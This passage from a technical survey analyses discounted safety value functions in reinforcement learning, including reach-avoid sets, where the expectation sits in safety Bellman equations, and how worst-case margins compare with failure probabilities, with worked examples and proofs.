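Agreement breaks down once the margin rises before it falls. Take a path with margins 1, 3 and then −4 for ever, with γ = 0.5. Working backwards, the recursion gives

D at the third state = −4

D at the second state = 0.5·3 + 0.5·min{3, −4} = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5

D at the first state = 0.5·1 + 0.5·min{1, −0.5} = 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25.

With random stopping, the run ends at the first state with probability 0.5, at the second with probability 0.25, and at the third or later with probability 0.25. The lowest margins so far are 1, 1 and −4, so

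R = 0.5·1 + 0.25·1 + 0.25·(−4) = −0.25.

The difference comes from runs that stop at the second state. Their lowest margin is 1, because they have already passed through a state with that margin. But the recursion computes the second state's value without using that earlier margin, so it scores such a run as 3. It averages the 3 with the −4 to get −0.5, and only then takes the minimum of that and 1, which is too late to reduce the 3 to 1.

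### Why R is never above D

The same thing happens on every path, by the inequality that makes the average of a minimum at most the minimum of the averages. Let R₀ and D₀ be the values from the first state of a path, R₁ and D₁ the values from the second, and so on. If the run continues past the first state, let L be the lowest margin from the second state until the run stops. The average of L is R₁, because the chance of stopping is the same at every step. Therefore

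R₀ = (1 − γ)g(x₀) + γ·(average of min{g(x₀), L})

≤ (1 − γ)g(x₀) + γ·min{g(x₀), R₁}.

Replacing R₁ with D₁ in the last expression gives D₀. If R₁ is at most D₁, then R₀ is at most D₀. If R₁ is larger than D₁, taking the minimum of each with g(x₀) can't widen the difference between them, so R₀ − D₀ is at most γ(R₁ − D₁).

Repeating the argument over n steps shows that R₀ − D₀ is either at most 0 or at most γⁿ times the difference between Rₙ and Dₙ. If the margins are bounded, so is that difference, and γⁿ shrinks to 0 as n grows, so R₀ − D₀ cannot be positive. Hence R ≤ D on every path with bounded margins, and the inequality still holds after averaging over random paths.

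Someone who wants R itself can learn it by adding the lowest margin so far, m, to the state. The equation becomes

V(x, m) = (1 − γ)m + γV(x′, min{m, g(x′)}),

which is an ordinary discounted sum with reward (1 − γ)m. It is a contraction, and standard algorithms apply, at the price of one more state variable.

Chen and colleagues build random stopping into their method more directly. They draw a random number of steps from a geometric distribution and take the worst margin over those steps. They also include the current estimate for the final state, with a probability that shrinks as the number of steps grows. A parameter λ sets the average number of states to 1/(1 − λ), and a separate parameter δ controls how often the estimate is included. Learning is stable for any δ below 1, so λ can approach 1 without making learning unstable. When δ is 0, their value is −R with λ in place of γ.

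R describes a run that stops at random more faithfully, but it can still hide late failure. In Example 5, R equals D, so it turns positive at the same N. In Example 7, replacing −4 with −2 gives R = 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, even though the system is still certain to fail if it keeps running.

### Safety sets are too large and reach-avoid sets too small

A discounted safety set consists of the states whose discounted value is non-negative. For deterministic systems, it contains every truly safe state because D is at least M, but Example 5 shows that it can also contain doomed states. Hsu and colleagues studied reach-avoid problems, in which a system must reach a target without failing on the way, and proved that their discounted set contains only states that can succeed. They note that the earlier safety-only equation does not provide this guarantee.

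This is because a run that stops before the system has failed counts as a success in a safety problem but as a failure in a reach-avoid problem, where the system still has to reach its target.

We can see this by turning Example 5 around. Let ℓ be a target margin, which is non-negative inside the target. With positive numbers for success, the equation of Hsu and colleagues for a fixed policy reads

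V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ℓ(x), g(x)} + γ min{ g(x), max{ℓ(x), V(x′)} }.

Suppose the safety margin g is always 1, and ℓ is −1 for N steps and 1 from then on. The value is 1 in the target. Before the system reaches the target, the equation reduces to V(x) = −(1 − γ) + γV(x′), or 1 + V(x) = γ(1 + V(x′)), so the starting value is 2γᴺ − 1. At γ = 0.99 this is negative from N = 69, even though the system is certain to arrive safely. The error from discounting is the same size as before, but here it leads to needless caution.

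Their general proof compares the two terms of the equation. The term for stopping now is never higher than the term for continuing, so a smaller γ, which puts more weight on stopping, can't raise the value. The sets therefore grow as γ increases. They approach the true set as γ tends to 1, provided the true set has an interior and the undiscounted value isn't flat along its boundary.

The guarantee covers exact solutions, but a neural network only approximates them. In tests, the false-success rate, which measures how often a state with a favourable predicted value led to failure, was 6.6% for a simulated car with a high turning rate and 20% for a lunar lander. Simulating the learned policy forward from each state and using the simulated result reduced the rate to zero for the cars, but this works only if the simulator is accurate. The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics. Averaging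 over random outcomes would bring back the problem in Example 2, where one large margin outweighs many failures.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids that problem by giving every safe arrival the same reward. It defines the value as the expected βᵏ, where β is the discount factor and k is the number of steps until the system first arrives safely. Runs that never arrive safely count as 0. This definition suits random systems, and discounting doesn't change which states have some chance of success. However, the value combines the probability of success and the delay into one number. With β = 0.99, certain arrival after 69 steps has a value of about 0.5, the same as a 50% chance of being in the target immediately and otherwise never arriving.

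### Discounts that keep the safe set

In 2018, Akametalu and colleagues considered the simplest discount for a minimum, which is to multiply the margin at time t by γᵗ. They rejected it because a minimum picks the lowest number. Shrinking a positive margin towards 0 makes it more likely to be the lowest, whereas a discount should make later margins matter less. They therefore subtracted a cap L, the highest possible margin, before discounting, and added it back at the end:

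Z = L + min over t of γᵗ(g(xₜ) − L).

This discounting moves later margins up towards the cap L. With L = 1, Example 5 gives Z = 1 − 2γᴺ, which equals D in the later equation. Setting the cap too high hides the failure even sooner. With L = 10, the late failure contributes 10 − 11γᴺ, so at γ = 0.99, Z is positive from N = 10 onwards.

Akametalu and colleagues knew that Z is never below the true value and gave a correction. If the lowest margin always comes within a known time τ, every unsafe state has Z at or below L(1 − γ^τ), so treating all states up to that threshold as dangerous catches every unsafe one. In their test on a simple system with position and velocity, the threshold was about 18% of L for the weaker discount and 33% for the stronger one. The threshold becomes very strict over long runs. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 500 steps, it is 99.3% of L, so a system that keeps a constant margin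 of half the cap would be treated as dangerous.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, returned to multiplying each margin by γᵗ, which the 2018 work had rejected. They derive a learning equation for an earlier value function by Choi and colleagues, and the equation is still a contraction. Since γᵗ is positive, the multiplication never changes a margin's sign, so the minimum is negative exactly when some margin is. Example 5 now has the value −γᴺ, which is negative for every N.

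With discounting, the size of the value no longer measures safety. On an endless safe run, γᵗg(xₜ) shrinks to 0, so a system that stays at margin 1 and one that stays at margin 100 both have the value 0. No value on an endless run is above 0, so only a strictly negative value indicates failure. Late failures also have values very close to 0. At γ = 0.99, a failure 459 steps away has a value of about −0.0099, and a learned function with errors of 0.01 could easily get its sign wrong.

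Replacing the minimum with a sum also keeps the set exact. *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 0 outside a chosen set and a negative cost inside it, then adds up the discounted costs. The total is negative exactly when the system enters the set. With a cost of −1 for each step in failure, Example 5 has the value −γᴺ/(1 − γ), which is again negative for every N. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle such a sum without a special equation.

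But safe states again all have the value 0, so Solanki and colleagues report that they couldn't extract the boundary of the set directly from their grid solution and drew it from the conventional minimum-based solution instead. When they trained a network on a similar problem, its values differed from the grid solution by 0.02 on average and by 0.10 at most. Errors of that size matter when a value of 0 means a state is safe and a value slightly below 0 means it is unsafe.

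*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) doesn't require a discount because it works over a fixed number of steps. It can optionally multiply g(xₜ) by γᵗ to encourage reaching a goal early. A failure within the fixed horizon keeps its full weight if no discount is used, but any later failure is ignored.

| Method | Value in Example 5 (N = 100, γ = 0.99) | Uncertainty in the dynamics |
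|---|---|---|
| Akametalu and colleagues, L = 1 | +0.27 | Worst case within a bounded set |
| Chen and colleagues, λ = 0.99, δ = 0 | +0.27 | None |
| Rao and colleagues | +0.27 | Random transitions and worst-case disturbances |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | −0.37 | None |
| Solanki and colleagues, cost −1 per step | −36.6 | None |
| *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, no discount, horizon of at least 100 | −1 | Worst-case disturbances |

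The two formulations that keep the exact set at any discount on an endless run therefore cover only deterministic systems, and Solanki and colleagues leave random ones to future work. Averaging the product γᵗg(xₜ) over random paths would not be enough. In Example 6, a path that fails at step k has the value −γᵏ, and the average is −q, or about −0.09. The negative sign is correct, because the system is certain to fail eventually. But with a risk of one in a million per step, the average is still negative, at about −0.0001, even though the system survives 1,000 steps with probability 99.9%. The sign of this average shows only whether failure is possible, so it is too strict a test for a chance constraint.

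## Where the average is taken in the safety equation

The safety equation compares the present margin with the value of the next state. A random system has several possible next states, so anyone who extends the equation to such a system has to put an average somewhere. It can go inside the minimum, around the minimum, or around the whole calculation for a path. The three choices give three values:

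U(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), E[U(x′)] }

W(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ E[ min{ g(x), W(x′) } ]

J(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ E[ min{ g(x), D of the rest } ]

Here x′ is the next state and E averages over everything that is still random. U averages the next-state values and then takes the minimum, while W takes the minimum for each possible next state and then averages. J, the expected discounted minimum margin from the earlier examples, takes every minimum along a path before averaging over paths.

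U and W each appear on both sides of their own equation, so a learning algorithm can store one number per state and update it. A learned function of this kind is called a safety critic. J is harder to learn because the right-hand side of its equation contains D, which depends on the whole remaining path.

In a deterministic system there is only one next state and one path, so U, W and J all equal D. Much of the literature considers only this case. The 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues lists seven methods that learn without a model of the system, and five of them assume no randomness or disturbance.

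### Example 8: averaging before the minimum

A system starts with margin 1. Its next state is absorbing and has margin 5 or −2 with equal probability. The average next value is 0.5·5 + 0.5·(−2) = 1.5, so at γ = 0.9

U = 0.1·1 + 0.9·min{1, 1.5} = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0.

For W, we take the minimum for each next state first. These minima are min{1, 5} = 1 and min{1, −2} = −2, which gives

W = 0.1·1 + 0.9·(0.5·1 + 0.5·(−2)) = 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35.

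J is also −0.35, because nothing random happens after the first step. The two paths have D = 1 and D = 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7, and their average is −0.35. The expected margin is 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−2) = −0.5, and the failure probability is 0.5.

U can never exceed the present margin, so 1.0 is the highest value this state could have. Even a system that could not fail would score no higher. U is this high because its average includes the full margin of 5, which outweighs the failure. The extra 4 does not affect M, because no path that starts at margin 1 can have a minimum above 1.

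### Example 9: a surplus one step later

W avoids this mistake only for the next step. Suppose the system starts at margin 1, moves to a state with margin 3, and then enters an absorbing state whose margin is equally likely to be 3 or −2.

At the second state, neither possible next value is above the present margin of 3, so the minimum changes nothing and U and W agree:

0.1·3 + 0.9·(0.5·3 + 0.5·(−2)) = 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75.

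Only one state can follow the start, so U and W agree there too:

U = W = 0.1·1 + 0.9·min{1, 0.75} = 0.1 + 0.675 = 0.775.

For J, we follow each path separately. On the safe path D is 3 at the second state and 0.1 + 0.9·1 = 1 at the start. On the failing path it is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5 at the second state and 0.1 + 0.9·(−1.5) = −1.25 at the start. Therefore

J = 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−1.25) = −0.125.

The expected margin is −0.5 and the failure probability is 0.5, as in Example 8. W averages the 3 and the −2 before comparing the result with the starting margin of 1.

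All three values can differ at once. Suppose the system starts at margin 1 and a fair coin sends it either to an absorbing state with margin 5 or to the second state of Example 9. The average next value is (5 + 0.75)/2 = 2.875, so U = 1. The other two values are W = 0.1 + 0.9·(0.5·1 + 0.5·0.75) = 0.8875 and J = 0.75·1 + 0.25·(−1.25) = 0.4375.

### Why J ≤ W ≤ U

The order can be explained with a game in which an observer watches a run and tries to record the lowest possible margin. At each state, the run ends with probability 1 − γ. If it ends, the observer must record the current margin. Otherwise, the observer can either record the current margin and leave or let the run continue.

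If the observer has to decide before seeing the next state, the average result is U. If they see the next state first, it is W. If they know the whole path in advance but not when the run will end, it is J. If they also know when the run will end, it is the random-stopping value R. Extra knowledge can only help the observer find a lower margin, so R ≤ J ≤ W ≤ U.

The algebraic proof uses two update rules. For any guess V, let

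T_U V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), E[V(x′)] }

T_W V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ E[ min{ g(x), V(x′) } ].

Both rules are monotone, which means that raising the guess never lowers the result. With bounded margins, both are also contractions, by the same argument as for the deterministic equation, because averaging can't increase the largest difference between two guesses. Applying T_U repeatedly therefore converges to U from any starting guess, and applying T_W repeatedly converges to W.

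By Jensen's inequality, T_W V ≤ T_U V for every guess V. Putting V = W gives

W = T_W W ≤ T_U W.

Because T_U is monotone, we can apply it to both sides again and again:

W ≤ T_U W ≤ T_U T_U W ≤ …

The sequence never decreases and it tends to U, so W ≤ U.

For J, fix the next state x′. The average of D over the paths that continue from x′ is J(x′), so Jensen's inequality gives

E[ min{ g(x), D of the rest } given x′ ] ≤ min{ g(x), J(x′) }.

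Averaging over x′ gives J ≤ T_W J. Applying T_W repeatedly, starting from J, then produces a nondecreasing sequence that converges to W, so J ≤ W.

The three values are equal if the margin never rises along any path, because taking the minimum then has no effect. They are also equal if every margin is +1 or −1. That is why the choice made no difference in Examples 2 and 6.

### What a learning algorithm finds

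A learning algorithm usually observes one next state at a time. It computes a target from that observation and moves its estimate a little way towards it. This is called temporal-difference learning. Chen and colleagues write the update for a critic in this form, which with positive margins for safe states reads

y = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), V(x′) }

new V(x) = V(x) + α·(y − V(x)),

where α is the step size. Their system is deterministic, so y has only one possible value at a given state and estimate. In a random system y varies with x′, and its average is exactly T_W V(x). Each update therefore moves V towards T_W V plus an error that averages to zero.

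Suppose the algorithm keeps one table entry per state, with a finite number of states and a fixed policy. A standard theorem on noisy updates, also used to prove that Q-learning converges, implies that the table V converges with probability 1 to W, the solution of the averaged equation. The theorem requires a contraction, errors of limited variance, and infinitely many visits to every state. The step sizes must also add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

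In Example 8, once the table holds the right values for the absorbing states, the target at the start is 0.1 + 0.9·1 = 1 after a good outcome and 0.1 + 0.9·(−2) = −1.7 after a bad one. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate is the plain average of the targets so far, which tends to −0.35, the value of W. An engineer who derived the U equation and then trained with this target would get a different function from U.

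If we draw several next states from the same state and average their values before taking the minimum, the average target falls in between. With two draws in Example 8, the average value is 5, 1.5 or −2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Taking the minimum changes these values to 1, 1 and −2, so the average target is 0.1 + 0.9·0.25 = 0.325. With ten draws it is about 0.78, and it approaches U = 1 as the number of draws grows. This method needs a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly.

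There is a way to learn U from single observations. Let A(x) be the average of U over the next states. It satisfies

A(x) = E[ (1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), A(x′) } ].

The average is now the outermost operation in A, so a target computed from one observed x′ is correct on average. The algorithm first learns A and then computes U(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), A(x) } as an extra step. In Example 8 the targets for A are 5 and −2, so A tends to 1.5 and U is 1, the least cautious of the three values.

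### Letting γ tend to 1 does not help

For Example 8, U equals 1 for every γ, while W and J both equal 1 − 1.5γ. For Example 9, U and W both equal 1 + 2γ − 2.5γ² when γ is at least 0.8, and J equals 1 + γ − 2.5γ².

| γ | Example 8: U | Example 8: W = J | Example 9: U = W | Example 9: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.350 | 0.775 | −0.125 |
| 0.99 | 1 | −0.485 | 0.530 | −0.460 |
| 0.999 | 1 | −0.499 | 0.503 | −0.496 |
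| Limit | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

As γ increases, J approaches the expected margin in both examples. U does not approach it in either example, and W does not in Example 9. The gap is 1.5γ in the first example and γ in the second, so it widens slightly as γ increases. Discounting and where the average is taken are separate sources of error, and raising γ reduces only the error from discounting.

Following the sampled path for two steps before using the critic would give J in Example 9. But adding another state with margin 3 before the random outcome would bring the error back. A critic whose only input is the present state has no record of the earlier margin of 1.

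Adding the lowest margin so far, m, to the state supplies the missing record, as in the earlier equation for the random-stopping value R. Since m can never rise, the minimum in the safety equation then has no effect, and U, W and J all equal R. In Example 8 this value is −0.35, as before. In Example 9, m is still 1 at the second state, whose value is 0.1·1 + 0.9·(0.5·1 + 0.5·(−2)) = −0.35. The starting value is therefore 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−0.35) = −0.215. As functions of γ, the starting values in the two examples are 1 − 1.5γ and 1 − 1.5γ², and both tend to the expected margin of −0.5 as γ approaches 1.

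The same is true of any system with bounded margins, because as γ tends to 1, the run lasts longer and the lowest margin so far tends to M. The limit is still an average, so Example 2 keeps its positive value.

### A flag instead of a margin

If only the fact of a past failure matters, the critic can use a yes-or-no flag in place of m. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) does this for systems that must reach a goal at the lowest cost without failing on the way. It adds two variables to the state, a flag for past failure and the remaining budget. The combined margin ĝ is zero or negative only if the system is at the goal, has never failed and has not exceeded the budget.

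Their discounted equation has its average outside the minimum:

V(x) = (1 − γ) ĝ(x) + γ E[ min{ ĝ(x), V(x′) } ].

This is the form of W, which is discounted because the undiscounted version is not a contraction. Here, though, low values are good, since the minimum occurs when the system is closest to its goal. The inequality J ≤ W is therefore cautious, because the learned value W can be higher than J, the average over complete paths, which makes success look less likely.

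In So and colleagues' setting, the gap is temporary. Their theory assumes deterministic dynamics, and the randomness comes from a policy that samples its actions during training. Afterwards they keep only the most likely action in each state and refit the value to that policy, which leaves nothing to average over. They list the deterministic assumption as a limitation. They also note that two policies that never reach the goal can have the same value even if only one of them is unsafe.

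### A safety theorem built on U

Rao and colleagues put the average inside the minimum. They also include an adversary that chooses a disturbance after seeing the controller's action. For a state s, action a and disturbance d, their safety critic satisfies

Q(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[Q(s′, a′, d′)] },

where a′ and d′ are what the controller and the adversary choose in the next state s′. With both policies fixed this has the form of U, and they prove that it is a contraction.

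When transitions are random, their safe set can include a state like the start state of Example 8, which has the highest possible value at every γ even though the system fails half the time.

The convergence analysis also assumes that the learner's sampled targets equal the right-hand side of the equation on average. Targets computed by taking the minimum with one observed next state don't meet this condition in Example 8, where they average −0.35 and the equation requires 1. Learning A first would meet it.

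The main safety theorem uses more than the sign of the safety critic to establish safety. It starts from the set Ω of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the adversary does. An action keeps the system in Ω if the next state lies in Ω with probability 1 under every disturbance. The controller chooses actions with a second learned function, the joint critic, which sums task rewards and caps the total using the safety critic.

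The theorem applies to a finite system and an idealised, continuous version of the learning process. It concerns the set of functions that give every action that keeps the system in Ω a value of at least 0, and every action that might leave Ω a clearly negative value for some disturbance. If the joint critic starts close to this set, it approaches the set exponentially fast and stays there once inside. A controller that follows a joint critic in this set keeps the system in Ω with probability 1 against every sequence of disturbances.

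That is a much stronger conclusion than a positive average, but it depends on Rao and colleagues' Assumption 3. For every state in Ω and every action that might take the system out of Ω, there must be a disturbance that can cause the exit and for which the safety critic is below zero by at least a fixed amount. They prove that the critic is never negative for actions that keep the system in Ω. They explain that the same proof doesn't work for actions that might take it out, because the value of leaving Ω depends on states outside it, where they have assumed nothing about the critic.

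### Example 10: a risky action with a positive value

A system is at margin 1 and has two actions. The first always leads to an absorbing state with margin 1, so it is certain to be safe. With probability q, the second leads to an absorbing state with margin −1, and otherwise it leads to the same state as the first. There is no disturbance to choose.

The start belongs to Ω because the first action is safe. The second action might leave Ω, so Assumption 3 requires its value to be negative. But its value is

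(1 − γ)·1 + γ·min{1, (1 − q)·1 + q·(−1)} = (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2q) = 1 − 2γq.

At q = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, so the assumption fails. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover this system. At this discount, it would do so only if the risky action failed more than 1/1.8 of the time, or about 56%.

U, W and J have the same value here because every margin is +1 or −1. As in Example 2, the good outcome outweighs the failure in the average, but here because it is likely rather than because its margin is large.

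Rao and colleagues multiply all margins by a large factor K, and several of their results need K to be large enough. A larger K can't make Assumption 3 hold, because K also multiplies the critic, and 0.82K is positive for every positive K. As they note, scaling by a positive number never changes a sign.

Deepening only the failure margin does work. If the failing state has margin −b, the value of the risky action becomes

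(1 − γ) + γ(1 − q − qb) = 1 − γq(1 + b),

which is negative when b is greater than 1/(γq) − 1. At q = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 that is 1/0.09 − 1, or about 10.11, so any failure margin below −10.11 brings the system under the assumption.

To choose b, the designer must know how small q can be. With q = 0.001, the failure margin must be below about −1,110. A delay also makes the requirement stricter. If the bad outcome leads to 20 more steps at margin 1 before the failure, the condition becomes b > 1/(γ²¹q) − 1, so b must exceed about 90 when q = 0.1. Delay can break the assumption even without randomness, since a failure that is certain to happen can have a positive value if it comes late enough, as in Example 5.

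A controller can still behave safely where the theorem says nothing. In Example 10, give the risky action a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0. The joint critic then gives the safe action a value of 0, the surviving state 0 and the failing state −K. For the risky action, the joint equation gives

0.1·min{1, K} + 0.9·min{1 − 0.1K, 0.82K}.

At K = 1 this is 0.1 + 0.9·0.82 = 0.838, and the controller takes the risk. At K = 20 it is 0.1 + 0.9·(−1) = −0.8, and the controller chooses the safe action. The choice changes at K = 1/0.09, or about 11.1. Scaling the margins helps here because it makes the failure large compared with the reward, even though the safety critic's value for the risky action is still positive.

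### What the tests measured

Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated control tasks in which an adversary pushed the robot's body. They did five training runs per task and tested each one 300 times, for 1,500 tests per task. Each time step in violation had a cost of 1. The average cost was 0.03 on the task with a one-legged hopping robot and at most 0.02 on the other ten.

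A run with any violation has a cost of at least 1, so an average cost of 0.03 means that at most about 3% of the test runs contained a violation. This limit is better evidence of safety than the sign of the critic. The comparison methods were less consistent. One had an average cost of about 153 on a running task, and a safety filter, which overrides a controller only when its action looks unsafe, averaged 0.35 on a walking task.

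However, the tests provide little evidence about where to take the average. The simulator's physics is deterministic once the controller and the adversary have acted, so the choice of actions is the only source of randomness after the start. In a separate test with no neural network, the researchers computed exact values for a simple system with position and velocity, using 60,379 states. The dynamics were again deterministic, which makes U, W and J identical.

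Raising K improved performance in the exact test. No setting produced violations, and the average shortfall from the best safe task value fell from 5.61 at K = 1,000 to 0.54 at K = 10,000 and zero at K = 20,000. But in the neural-network tests, raising K too far made training unstable on one walking task. The researchers list this instability as a limitation, along with the fact that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee.

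### A 0/1 margin removes the gap

The gap between U, W and J comes from margins that rise above the present one. An engineer who wants only the failure probability can remove such margins by scoring each state as failed or not. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took this route. Their reachability estimation function φ(s) is the probability that a path from s ever enters a failure state. They prove that it satisfies

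φ(s) = max{ 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, E[φ(s′)] }.

The average is inside the maximum, as it is inside the minimum for U, but here moving it outside gives the same result. In a failure state the maximum is 1 whatever comes next. In any other state the maximum is of 0 and a number that is never negative, so φ is the average of the next values. The recursion gives exactly 0.5 for the starts of Examples 8 and 9, and for the risky action in Example 10 it gives 0.1, which an engineer can compare directly with a chance constraint.

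Ganai and colleagues made the change because an earlier method worked only for deterministic systems. That method, from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), used the largest future violation as the safety value, with the equation V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)}, where h(s) is positive when s is a failure state. Ganai and colleagues argue that with random transitions, the question of whether a state is safe no longer has a yes-or-no answer.

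The sampled target used in training is max{indicator, γp(s′)}, where p is the learned estimate and the indicator is 1 in failure. A single observed next state gives the right answer on average, so this target avoids the problem with sampled targets for U. But the discount again makes later failures count for less. The solution is the average of γᵏ, where k is the number of steps until the first failure, and runs that never fail count as 0. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.45 for Example 8 and 0.405 for Example 9. For Example 6 it is 0.09, as before, even though failure is eventually certain.

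In Ganai and colleagues' experiments, their complete method had the best balance of reward and violations across six tasks. On one task, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. The probability estimate alone does not explain these results. When Ganai and colleagues kept it but went back to using the largest future violation as the safety value, violations were very high. Their complete method instead minimises the discounted sum of violations, which also falls when a policy avoids smaller violations.

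### Why the undiscounted equation has extra solutions

Without the discount, φ is not the only solution of its equation. A critic that outputs 1 for every state, rating each as certain to fail, also satisfies it, because the average is then 1, and the maximum of that average and either 0 or 1 is also 1.

The safety equation in Example 2 has a range of solutions. The failing state must have the value 1, but the safe absorbing state's value only has to equal itself, so it can be any number c between 0 and 1. The start then has the value 0.9 + 0.1c. Its correct value is 0.9, which corresponds to c = 0.

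The failure probability is always the smallest non-negative solution. To see this, let f be any such solution and let φₙ(s) be the probability of failing within n steps. At n = 0, φ₀ is just the 0/1 indicator, which f can't be below. If φₙ ≤ f in every state, then

φₙ₊₁(s) = max{ indicator, E[φₙ(s′)] } ≤ max{ indicator, E[f(s′)] } = f(s).

So φₙ ≤ f for every n. As n grows, φₙ tends to φ, so φ ≤ f. The proof also shows how to calculate the failure probability, since repeated updates from a guess of 0 everywhere increase towards it. This doesn't work from a guess of 1 everywhere, because the updates leave that guess unchanged.

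Yu and colleagues' equation has the same weakness, since any constant at or above the highest value of h satisfies it. A discount removes the extra solutions but also changes the correct one. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (2024) omits the discount. For deterministic systems with yes-or-no safety values, it shows that all solutions but a single spurious one describe a largest region in which the system can always avoid failure. Its learning algorithm rules out the spurious solution using data already known to be safe.

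Known safe states also help with the failure probability. In Example 2, fixing the safe state at 0 leaves 0.9 as the only possible value for the start. In any finite system, the solution is unique if, from every starting state, the system eventually reaches a failure or a state fixed at 0 with probability 1. The engineer then gets the exact failure probability without a discount, but has to know in advance which states are permanently safe.

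## When the worst case and the safety probability disagree

Whether a failure probability of 0 and a non-negative worst-case margin give the same guarantee depends on whether "worst case" covers every path that can occur or every disturbance in a chosen set. The system alone determines which paths can occur, but the engineer chooses the disturbance set and can change the worst case by choosing a different one.

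### Over every path that can occur

In a finite Markov chain, the worst-case margin over possible paths is non-negative exactly when the safety probability is 1.

If the worst-case margin is negative, some possible path enters a failure state after a finite number of steps. Each of those steps has positive probability, so the product of their probabilities is positive, and the system fails with at least that probability. In Example 1 the product was (1/2)⁶ = 1/64.

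If the worst-case margin is non-negative, a failure requires a step of probability 0 at some time. A run has only countably many steps, and a union of countably many events of probability 0 has probability 0. The safety probability is therefore 1, even for an endless run.

The proof also gives a lower bound on the probability of failure when failure is possible. In a chain with m states, the shortest route to failure visits no state twice, so it has at most m − 1 steps. If every possible step has probability at least r, a run of m − 1 steps fails with probability at least rᵐ⁻¹. With five states and r = 0.1, this bound is 0.0001.

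The equivalence can fail in a continuous state space. Suppose the next state is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and the margin is −1 at the point 0.5 and 1 everywhere else. The probability of landing on 0.5 is 0, so the safety probability is 1, even if the system draws a new state at every step forever. But 0.5 is a possible state, and a path through it has M = −1. The proof fails here because a step to any single point has probability 0.

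We can restore the equivalence by defining the worst case as the highest number that M stays at or above with probability 1. In this example that number is 1. A continuous margin function also avoids the problem. If it is negative at 0.5, it is negative on an interval around 0.5, and the system lands in that interval with positive probability. The signed distance to the single point 0.5 avoids it too, because it is 0 at that point, which counts as acceptable.

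Even in a finite chain, the equivalence applies only to a safety probability of exactly 1. Suppose a system starts with margin 1 and then moves to an absorbing state, whose margin is −1 with probability one in a million and 1 otherwise. The system meets a 99.9% chance constraint, but its worst-case margin is −1, the same as in Example 2, where the system failed nine times in ten.

### Example 11: safe within three standard deviations

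A system starts at x = 0. Each subsequent state is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently of the current state. The margin is g(x) = 3.1σ − |x|.

An engineer might decide to consider disturbances of up to 3σ in either direction, since a single draw falls in that range 99.73% of the time. The largest such disturbance gives

3.1σ − 3σ = +0.1σ,

so the worst-case margin over the set is positive. But the system fails whenever a draw falls outside ±3.1σ, which has probability 0.001935 at each step. The draws are independent, so the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is

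1 − (1 − 0.001935)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.856.

The worst-case margin over all disturbances is minus infinity, because a Gaussian variable has no largest value. The same system therefore has a worst-case margin of +0.1σ or −∞, depending on the set of disturbances. Neither margin changes with the length of the run, but the failure probability rises from 1.9% over ten steps to 85.6% over 1,000.

The system is certain to fail if it runs forever. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that this is typical of systems with additive Gaussian noise. The safety probability of such a system over an infinite time is 0 unless it can reach a region that it never leaves.

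### From a disturbance set to a probability

There is a link between the worst case over a set and the failure probability. Suppose that no sequence of disturbances from the set causes a failure within T steps. A run that fails must then contain at least one disturbance from outside the set. If each disturbance leaves the set with probability η, then

P(failure within T steps) ≤ P(at least one disturbance leaves the set) ≤ Tη.

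The last step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The disturbances don't need to be independent. If they are, the middle probability is exactly 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ, which gives a slightly tighter bound.

For Gaussian noise and T = 1,000, the figures are:

| Disturbance set | η | Tη | 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
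| ±3σ | 0.0027 | 2.70 | 0.933 |
| ±3.5σ | 0.000465 | 0.465 | 0.372 |
| ±4σ | 0.0000633 | 0.0633 | 0.0614 |
| ±4.42σ | 0.00000987 | 0.00987 | 0.00982 |

At ±3σ the bound on the failure probability over 1,000 steps is 2.7, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. At ±4.42σ the bound is just under 1%, but it applies only to a system that is safe over that whole range. Example 11 is not safe over that range, because its worst-case margin there is −1.32σ. If the designer widened the limit from 3.1σ to 4.5σ, the margin would be +0.08σ and the bound would apply. The actual failure probability over 1,000 steps would then be about 0.68%.

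Longer runs need a larger set, but with Gaussian noise the set grows slowly. To keep Tη at 1% over a million steps, the set has to extend to about ±5.73σ, only 30% wider than for 1,000 steps. With noise whose probability of exceeding k falls as 1/k², the set would have to be about 32 times as wide as for 1,000 steps.

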